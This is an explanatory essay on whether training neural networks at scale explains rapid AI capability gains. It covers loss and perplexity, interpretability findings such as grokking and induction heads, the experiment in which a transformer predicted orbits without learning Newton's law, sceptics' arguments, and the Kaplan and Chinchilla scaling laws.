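# Why training neural networks at scale has produced fast capability gains, and whether the gains will continue

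## The claim that general learning explains AI's rapid gains

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program acquires its abilities from examples, through many small adjustments, instead of from instructions that a programmer wrote for each ability. All large language models are built this way, including those behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their abilities have grown quickly, and the chief executive and the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have both defended the same explanation. According to this "learning explanation", a general training procedure, given enough data and computation, finds the rules that produced the data, so nobody has to engineer the skills one by one. Many who accept it infer that progress will stay fast as long as companies supply more computation, more data and better methods, but that is a separate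 and more fragile claim.

### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer of units multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, called *parameters*, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results on. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early version in the late 1950s, the perceptron, which changed the strength of its connections with experience. Current language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI.

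A new network starts with random parameters, so its first outputs are noise. *Gradient descent* improves the parameters using one batch of examples at a time. For each batch, it calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and how steeply, then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The total number of arithmetic operations in all these steps, counted in FLOP, is the model's *training compute*.

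A language model's training examples are text, split into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a passage, and gradient descent raises the probability of the token that did come next. In *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, a podcast published by Timothy B. Lee, co-host Dean Ball describes this as predicting trillions of tokens of internet text. The model at the end of pretraining, before any further training, is called the *base model*.

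The score that pretraining improves is the *loss*, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for the other tokens and average the results. With invented probabilities for one model at two points in its training:

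| Text so far | Next token | Probability, early | −ln | Probability, later | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | | **2.84** | | **2.38** |

In symbols, $L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the actual $i$-th token and $N$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is $e^L$, here about 17 early on and 11 later. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no predictor achieves this on real text, because more than one token can often plausibly come next ("I really like cheese" is just as good a sentence). In a separate explainer, Raschka warns that the number can be compared only on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way, and that it does not directly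 measure reasoning or factual accuracy.

*Reinforcement learning* usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Roughly, according to Raschka, pretraining gives the model its knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge.

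Most arguments about speed use two measures of the resulting ability. One is the *time horizon*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines its usual form as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its horizon is two hours, however long the model itself takes. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

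The research organisation Epoch AI takes a broader sample with its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks (fixed tests with a scoring rule) into one score per model. The score has no natural unit, and Epoch has changed the statistical model behind it (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so comparing scores from different editions requires care. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models implied.

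### Who has made the claim, and on what grounds

For a long time, most AI researchers wrote human knowledge into programs by hand instead of having the programs learn it. Transformer recounts that in the 1970s some of them asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program left out anything the doctors could not put into words, and adding a new skill required more interviews and more rules.

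*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case against that approach. Rich Sutton, who helped to found modern reinforcement learning, finds the same pattern across 70 years of research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a cruder method eventually wins by using far more computation for search or learning. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of specialists who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Some 20 years later, search succeeded in Go too, with the help of learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, a method that assumes a fixed amount of it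 will lose to one that can use more.

Sutton's evidence is a handful of successes he chose. He does not count the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed, and he concedes in his vision example that the successful networks keep a little built-in structure. He also wants agents "that can discover like we can", rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. Language models fit this goal poorly, because their training data consist largely of things people discovered and wrote down.

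The essayist Gwern applied the idea to language models in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model 117 times the size of its predecessor. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern took this as support for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Human writing depends throughout on logic, causality and facts about the world. A model first learns the easy regularities, such as spelling, and can then reduce its remaining errors only by learning harder ones, such as those that determine whether ice cream in a freezer will "melt" or "freeze".

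Gwern explains why this argument failed to persuade him for years. Many algorithms are universal in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Prediction might have required more text than exists, or the models might have kept absorbing surface facts without ever reaching anything like reasoning. He changed his mind because GPT-3 worked. Its success is a good reason to drop the most pessimistic of those doubts, but a weaker reason to believe that no limit lies ahead.

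Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the most sweeping version of the claim in *The Intelligence Age* (2024). He wrote that humanity had found "an algorithm that could really, truly learn any distribution of data". A distribution describes how likely each possible piece of data is. Altman said the algorithm really learns the underlying "rules" that produce the data, and that it gets better at helping people solve hard problems as compute and data grow. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI was then reportedly raising more than $6 billion. The timing does not make him wrong, but he offered no test of his claim about rules.

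Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stated the claim more technically in a November 2026 post, in which OpenAI also disclosed the losses of its base models. He describes modern AI as fundamentally the training of a compressor. Compression and prediction are equivalent because an ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token of probability $p$. In the chocolate example, the later model could store "chocolate" in 3.6 bits instead of the 5.6 the earlier one needed, so a lower loss means a smaller file (leaving aside the size of the model itself). In Pachocki's simplified picture, a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then draws out the model's latent abilities by prompting, further training or reinforcement learning. He sees most of the field's many techniques as ways to harness what pretraining has produced.

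### A weak reading and a strong one

"Scaling works" can mean two quite different things. On the weak reading, more scale keeps lowering the loss. On the strong reading, scale alone will yield any ability that humans have. (Gwern's "weak scaling hypothesis" is something else again: the view, which he ascribed to the laboratory DeepMind, that researchers must invent the parts of an intelligent system piece by piece, though each part can then scale.)

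The weak reading is a claim about a curve, which anyone can check with a series of models and some text the models have not seen. The strong reading is much harder to make precise. It has almost no content if data and computation are unlimited, for the reason Gwern gave about universe-sized computers. It is informative only if someone could build and pay for a system at the scale it requires.

Sceptics argue that a procedure that learns everything eventually may still learn some things too slowly to matter. Transformer points out that a teenager in Florida qualifies for a driving test after 50 supervised hours, while the system that drives Waymo's robotaxis has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Ilya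 Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field now needs new research ideas, tested on big computers. Both men's views are compatible with the weak reading of the claim.

The word "alone" is also hard to defend, even for proponents. Pachocki grants that written chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi reads OpenAI's own series as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models improved a great deal by other means in that time. A defender of the strong reading can reply that reinforcement learning is also a general procedure that can make use of more computation, and so should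 count as scale. That seems fair, but it changes the claim, because reinforcement learning needs somebody to choose the practice tasks and define success, which next-token prediction never required.

### From the explanation to the forecast

The inference from the learning explanation to continued fast progress has four premises:

1. Training finds general rules behind the data, and does not merely store examples.
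2. Loss falls regularly as compute, data and model size grow.
3. Lower loss brings new abilities.
4. The inputs will keep growing.

Therefore ability will keep growing fast.

The word "fast" appears only in the conclusion, so the premises must together show why the gains are fast. The second premise gives less support for this than it seems to, because the usual fitted formulas are power laws, in which each further cut of a given proportion in the removable part of the loss requires multiplying the inputs by the same factor. If compute grew by a fixed amount each year, the improvements would therefore keep shrinking, so the fourth premise has to mean that compute grows exponentially or that better methods get more from each unit of it. The third premise depends on how much ability improves for a given drop in loss, which nobody knows. Pachocki himself says that it was not clear beforehand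 which capabilities would appear at which loss.

The argument's generality depends on its first premise. If a model lowered its loss mainly by remembering more text, a better score would give little reason to expect success on new problems. "Ability" in the conclusion could also mean either test scores or useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the two have diverged widely, because real tasks are messier than benchmarks imply and the tasks models can manage are much shorter.

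Some people at the laboratories add a feedback loop to this claim. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Zvi quotes, says roughly that a lower number means a better model, clever ideas lower the number, and better models are better at producing clever ideas. If that loop is strong, growth in chips and data matters less, because the models themselves help improve the methods.

The explanation can be true even if the forecast is false, because the forecast also depends on the fourth premise, which concerns factories, electricity, money and the supply of text rather than how networks learn. OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025) reports that each earlier GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern. Epoch estimates that GPT-5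 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the processors used for training) at the start of 2025, and that a run of that size would have occupied at least 200,000 of them while the company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments.

The shortage of computing capacity is not evidence about whether gradient descent finds rules. Researchers reduced the effect of the shortage by finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Without these methods, progress could have slowed sharply even if the learning explanation is correct. Training a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which Josh You calls unrealistic. He thinks one every three years might be feasible, though capacity would still have to grow fivefold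 each year.

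## How training to predict can find the rules behind the data

When a model learns a rule of arithmetic or physics during pretraining, it does so because the rule helps predict the next token. Researchers have examined the inner workings of small networks and found such rules in enough detail to write them down. They have also trained a network that predicts planetary orbits almost perfectly but shows no sign of having learned Newton's law of gravitation.

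### Why prediction rewards rules

Modular arithmetic works like a clock face. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 30 makes 17. Suppose a model's training text is full of such sums. The model can lower its loss on the sums it has already met by storing their answers. On a sum it has not met, stored answers are no help, and it can only beat a one-in-113 guess by adding. (Rules that apply more often save more, so training tends to pick them up earlier.)

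A model that predicts text well can be used to compress it, because likelier tokens can be given shorter codewords. Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. They can be given the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends, and each has exactly $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the tokens occur with those probabilities, this code averages 1.75 bits per token, while a code that ignored the probabilities would need 2. For probabilities that are not powers of two, a method called arithmetic coding gets very close to $-\log_2 p$ bits per token over a long message. A good compressor is also a good predictor, because giving a token an $n$-bit codeword amounts to giving it a probability of $2^{-n}$.

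The full addition table modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. Without the rule, storing each answer takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits, so compressing the whole table takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. The rule fits in a line of code, and with it the answers take almost no additional space. Including a rule improves compression whenever the rule takes less space than it saves.

This argument has two gaps. It shows that learning the rule would save bits, but gradient descent might still store answers in the parameters if they have room. And a rule that saves bits need not be the one that produced the data, because any rule that gives the same predictions saves the same number of bits.

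### Room to memorise, and a preference for simplicity

Neural networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data. Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) by training standard image-recognition networks on images whose correct labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but they could do no better than chance on new images because the labels had no connection to the pictures. Networks of the same design trained on the true labels did well on new images. Limited capacity therefore cannot be the reason networks generalise.

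That result troubled theorists because the classical guarantees of generalisation depend on limiting the functions a learner can choose from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that such a guarantee can be valid for a network that fits its training data exactly, yet too loose to be informative.

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples, so a learner can generalise only if it has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to learn some functions rather than others. The leading proposal is that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis tested this without any training. They set the parameters of a small network at random many times and recorded which function it computed each time. The network took seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow $2^{128}$ different functions, so if all were equally likely, the same one would almost never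 appear twice. Simple functions appeared repeatedly, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, because far more parameter settings compute a given simple function than a given complicated one. On this account, a network trained on true labels usually learns a simple function that fits them. No simple function fits random labels, so a network trained on those learns a complicated one.

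Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that none of this is special to neural networks. A polynomial with far more coefficients than data points, trained with a heavier penalty on higher powers, will fit noise if the data are noise and draw a smooth curve if one fits. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, because the penalty favours simple functions without ruling out the others. He thinks existing theory can account for it, but Zhao writes that deep learning's success exceeds "the explanatory reach of any single classical framework".

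The meaning of "simple" matters more for the learning explanation. A function is simple for a network if many parameter settings produce it, and how many do depends on the network's design and how the data are coded. A clumsy-looking formula could therefore be simpler for a network than a law that a physicist can write in one line.

### Modular addition, read out of the parameters

The clearest case of a learned rule comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a one-layer *transformer*, a small version of the network design behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. In a transformer, *attention heads* carry information from one position in the text to another, and ordinary layers then process each position separately. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and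 tested it on the rest.

The network soon got all the training sums right but nearly all the unseen sums wrong, as you would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was computing. It adds by turning a dial:

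1. The first set of parameters places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the pair $\cos(w_k a), \sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. With $k=1$, the numbers 0 to 112 sit evenly round the circle.
2. The two numbers now stand at the angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The attention heads and the next layer combine their pairs through two schoolbook identities, $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$ and $\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$. This is the same as turning the dial by $a$ and then by $b$.
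3. For every candidate answer $c$, the last layer turns the dial back by $c$, giving $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The right answer brings the dial back to its starting point, where the cosine has its highest value, 1.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies.

The last step is needed because a single frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly. For 100 + 30, the right answer, 17, scores 1 at every frequency, but with $k=1$ the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, at which 18 scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. Adding these scores with equal weights gives 17 a total of 5 and 18 a total of −1.97.

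To test whether the network relies on the wave patterns they had found in it, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its computation. When they deleted everything in the output except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) that the last layer uses to read the result, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing. This is unusually direct evidence that the network uses the wave patterns.

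They also tracked how the rule formed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, the dial mechanism grew while accuracy on unseen sums barely moved. Over the next 4,600 passes, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on unseen sums finally jumped. Training included *weight decay*, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. This favours the dial mechanism because it works with smaller parameters than the memorised table. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the same competition and hypothesises that only two families of circuits matter to the loss on this task, one that memorises and one that generalises.

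The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on this task did not generalise at all without weight decay or similar regularisation. They therefore learned the rule partly because people chose a training recipe that favoured it. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and the network improved on seen and unseen sums at the same time.

Later studies have found mechanisms similar to the dial elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work which found that different training settings lead to different circuits for the same task, and that some network designs use far more frequencies than others.

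*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime also works by adding on a dial. Multiplication had looked like an exception because researchers searched for a few clean frequencies and found every frequency in use, which the paper traces to their method of analysis. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Once the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, a few clean frequencies appear. A researcher who finds no rule in a network may therefore have looked for it in the wrong form.

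### Induction heads

Addition modulo 113 is a closed world of 12,769 cases. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a rule that arises when transformers train on ordinary text. If token A came before token B earlier in the passage, and A has just appeared again, the rule is to predict B. Two attention heads in different layers carry it out:

1. The first head copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The position of B now carries the note "preceded by A".
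2. When A appears again, the second head, the *induction head*, looks for a position with that note, finds B and raises the probability that B comes next.

The order explains why one layer is not enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that B and the second A start with no information in common that a head could match.

The rule works whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice, a test on which a stored table of common phrases would not help. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, models that had acquired the heads became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name reappeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. These errors are as informative as the improvements, because following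 the rule would produce them.

The heads form suddenly. In models with more than one layer, they appeared after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the loss curve has a bump at that point. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measure this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4, which means the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on geometric average. The gap then stayed at that level for the rest of training in both small and large models.

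To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could carry out the rule. One-layer models then showed the improvement, which they never did otherwise. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads destroyed almost all of the ability to learn from earlier text. Olsson and colleagues did not remove the heads from large models and had as few as 15 snapshots of their training, so the evidence there is a correlation. Some other change, such as the model first using two layers together, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

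The two cases show that gradient descent can build a general procedure that nobody wrote, because the procedure lowers the loss. This supports the forecast's first premise, that training finds general rules, but only by showing that it can happen. The cases don't show how much of a large model's ability consists of such procedures, and the evidence from more complex tasks is mixed. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the internal vectors of a language model trained only on text form a map of the world when projected onto a suitable plane. But *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites two analyses, one of a model trained on the board game Othello and one of language models doing arithmetic, that both found "bags of heuristics", large collections of narrow rules of thumb, where a single coherent method would have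 been enough.

### A model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a good predictor has found the law that produced its data. In the 17th century, Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, $F \propto m_1 m_2/r^2$, that also applied to problems far beyond orbits. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

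They used Newtonian mechanics to simulate 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recorded the positions at regular intervals, and turned every coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on this data, about 20 billion tokens, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its $R^2$ was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. When it predicted one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 1/6,000 that of a forecast that the planet would not move.

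The test for Newton's law relies on the idea that a learner's assumptions show in how it extrapolates from little data. Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and gave it the true force at only 1% of the points in our own solar system. A model that had organised its knowledge of orbits around forces should have needed little more. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then gave it force data from thousands of other solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by its answers. They did this for five random samples:

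| Sample | Force law implied by the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| Newton's law, for comparison | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas do not even contain the distance $r$. The search program did not cause these errors, since it recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the force predictions came from a very simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

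A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the model may have failed because positions alone cannot reveal the masses in the formula. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the model two force readings from every test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. A version with two bodies of similar mass also failed.

The same team found a clue in Othello to what such models learn instead. Their transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time. But when they trained models to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, the reconstructed boards often contained errors, and these errors often left the set of legal moves unchanged. We should expect this from the compression argument, because telling apart two boards that allow the same moves does little to improve the next prediction.

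Pretraining still helped with new tasks, evidently because even incomplete knowledge of the board was very useful. Vafa and colleagues trained models to identify which player had more pieces. The transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, while one that started from scratch reached 75.4%.

Liu and colleagues responded to the orbit experiment by looking for the cause of the model's failure, and found one in the tokens. Cutting space into 7,000 unrelated bins per axis removes the information that neighbouring bins are close together. The model had recovered this information only in part, so a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds in its internal map. A model that cannot measure distance reliably cannot find a law that depends on it. They therefore used a simplified version of the task, fed in the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise during training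 to stop errors from building up. The new model found Kepler's solution. Given the last 100 positions, it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly ($R^2$ about 0.998), but the force less precisely (about 0.9).

Newton's solution appeared when they cut the input to the last two positions. For short time steps, the next position is roughly

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2,$$

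where $a$ is the acceleration that the force causes. Two positions supply everything except $a$, so the network has to work it out. The force was now readable at an $R^2$ of about 0.999, and the dimensions of the ellipse at only about 0.9.

This reply successfully defends the transformer as a design, but it raises another problem for the learning explanation. The researchers knew that Newtonian mechanics needs only two positions, and they built that knowledge in. The model with the long input also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lower error on this task therefore means choosing one that fits Kepler's ellipses over one that uses Newtonian mechanics.

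Altman's claim that the algorithm learns the underlying "rules" that produce the data is therefore too strong. Training finds rules that are good enough for the prediction task, in a form that suits the network and the way its data is encoded. These models predicted extremely well, so their results don't undermine the weak reading of "scaling works", that more scale keeps lowering the loss. They do cast doubt on whether good prediction leads to success on new kinds of problem. Large language models differ in that their training text states Newton's law explicitly. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and a few force values, without saying that they were forces, and most of the models' guesses for the remaining values were poor. But that was a small test on five solar systems, with models from 2025.

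### The sceptics' wider case

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, makes a more general argument from such doubts. He grants that language models have strong and general abilities, but he thinks many mechanisms could predict words well, including a massive collection of simple heuristics. Given enough data, such a collection would do well in situations like those in its training data. He judges a system by how far it can extrapolate to situations unlike its training data, and how much data it needs to do so.

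Skalse also gives reasons to expect gradient descent to fall short. Human thought seems to use discrete symbols that combine according to a grammar, and he considers it unlikely that gradient descent would produce such representations. Reasoning with variables, as a computer program does, is also very powerful, but he compares a neural network to a fixed circuit.

The usual reply is that these arguments would also rule out human intelligence, because the brain is finite and the firing of its neurons does not look like a grammar. Skalse answers that nobody knows what determines the brain's wiring, while researchers know how networks learn and can judge what that process is likely to produce.

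Evidence from inside the networks seems a better guide than either analogy. Induction heads are evidence against the point about variables, because their rule applies to any A and B, though it is about the simplest possible operation on variables. The orbit and Othello results favour Skalse's view. To the extent that he is right, his argument weakens the strong reading, that scale alone will yield any human ability, but not the weak reading.

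Skalse also points to models that performed well after training on text with scrambled word order, which suggests to him that they do not process language as people do. But a model still needs rules to predict scrambled text. If it is given the scrambled equation "= 32 44 +" and has to supply the missing number, it should divide its probability among 76, 12 and −12, which requires addition and subtraction.

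Yann LeCun objects to what language models predict. Transformer describes his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, so it can discard detail that a model of words or pixels would have to reproduce. LeCun wants to pair it with a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons to new situations. A robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. So far, planning with such models works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

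JEPA is also a neural network that learns by predicting, so LeCun does not object to general learning itself. He disputes that predicting tokens is the right way to achieve it, which again concerns the strong reading. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) offers some evidence against him. Adding images and sound to the training data has not made models improve much faster with scale, and training on robot data has shown no transfer to other tasks, but robots have gained a lot from models pretrained on text.

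In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever objected that today's models generalise much worse than people and need far more data to learn the same thing. Hardly anyone disputes that they need more data, and Gwern finds none of the usual explanations for the gap satisfactory. Most of the enormous amount of data people take in through their senses is repetitive, and deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, so Gwern doesn't think sensory input explains it. Gwern also rejects the idea that children choose what to learn from as an efficient learner would, because they will watch the same video hundreds of times.

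Yet Gwern also lists comparisons in which networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals do. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and have learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. A network may learn slowly at first and much faster once it has a broad base to build on. If so, Sutskever's objection applies mainly to the amount of data needed to build that base, and doesn't settle whether the finished model contains general rules. The amount still matters to the forecast, because the supply of text is limited.

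Gwern links the puzzle to grokking. He guesses that brains may be very large networks that learn in big, rough steps from little data. They would perform badly for a long time and memorise little, but end up with solutions that generalise well. He rates the idea "unlikely", but proposes testing it by training a model with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps at a high learning rate, then measuring how well it handles arithmetic and images designed to fool it.

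## How loss falls as compute, data and model size grow

Researchers can measure how fast loss falls without knowing whether a model has learned rules or a bag of heuristics. They train a series of models, each larger than the last or trained on more data, and record each model's loss on text it has not seen. On ordinary axes the losses drop steeply and then flatten, but on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples, they lie close to a straight line over the range anyone has measured. A straight line on logarithmic axes represents a *power law*, and the formula researchers fit to the points is called a *scaling law*.

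### Three rounds of measurement

The first broad survey was *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu. They used about 50 years of processor time to study translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They cut each training set into subsets that roughly doubled in size, and searched for the best model for each subset. In all four fields the error fell as a power of the amount of data, but at very different rates. In speech recognition the exponent was about 0.30, so ten times the data halved the error. For models that predict the next word it was about 0.066, so halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times the data. Existing theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1.

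Better network designs did not make the slope steeper. Three designs for word prediction had almost exactly the same exponent, although one was about 1.5% less accurate than another throughout. Hestness and colleagues also found that the power law holds only once there is enough data. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object, their image models did no better than guessing. They expected mislabelled or unpredictable data to stop further improvement eventually, but they saw this only in toy problems.

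In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues mainly studied transformers that predict text, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and 22 million to 23 billion tokens of training data. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute when the other factors were not limiting, with exponents of 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050 respectively. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%. The network's shape mattered far less, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. Loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, also fell in parallel.

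Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They confirmed that loss falls regularly with scale, but disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to allocate a given amount of compute.

### How to divide compute between model size and data

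Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $C = 6ND$ operations. For each token, running the network requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters requires about four more operations per parameter. With a fixed amount of compute, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as many tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. In their analysis, the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to 0.5 for both model size and data, so each should grow about 3.2 times for the same increase in compute.

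Developers had been training models as Kaplan recommended. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. This was a demanding test of their own recommendation, since one of the methods behind it relied on runs at nine fixed compute budgets, the largest about 1/190 of Gopher's. They acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at Gopher's scale.

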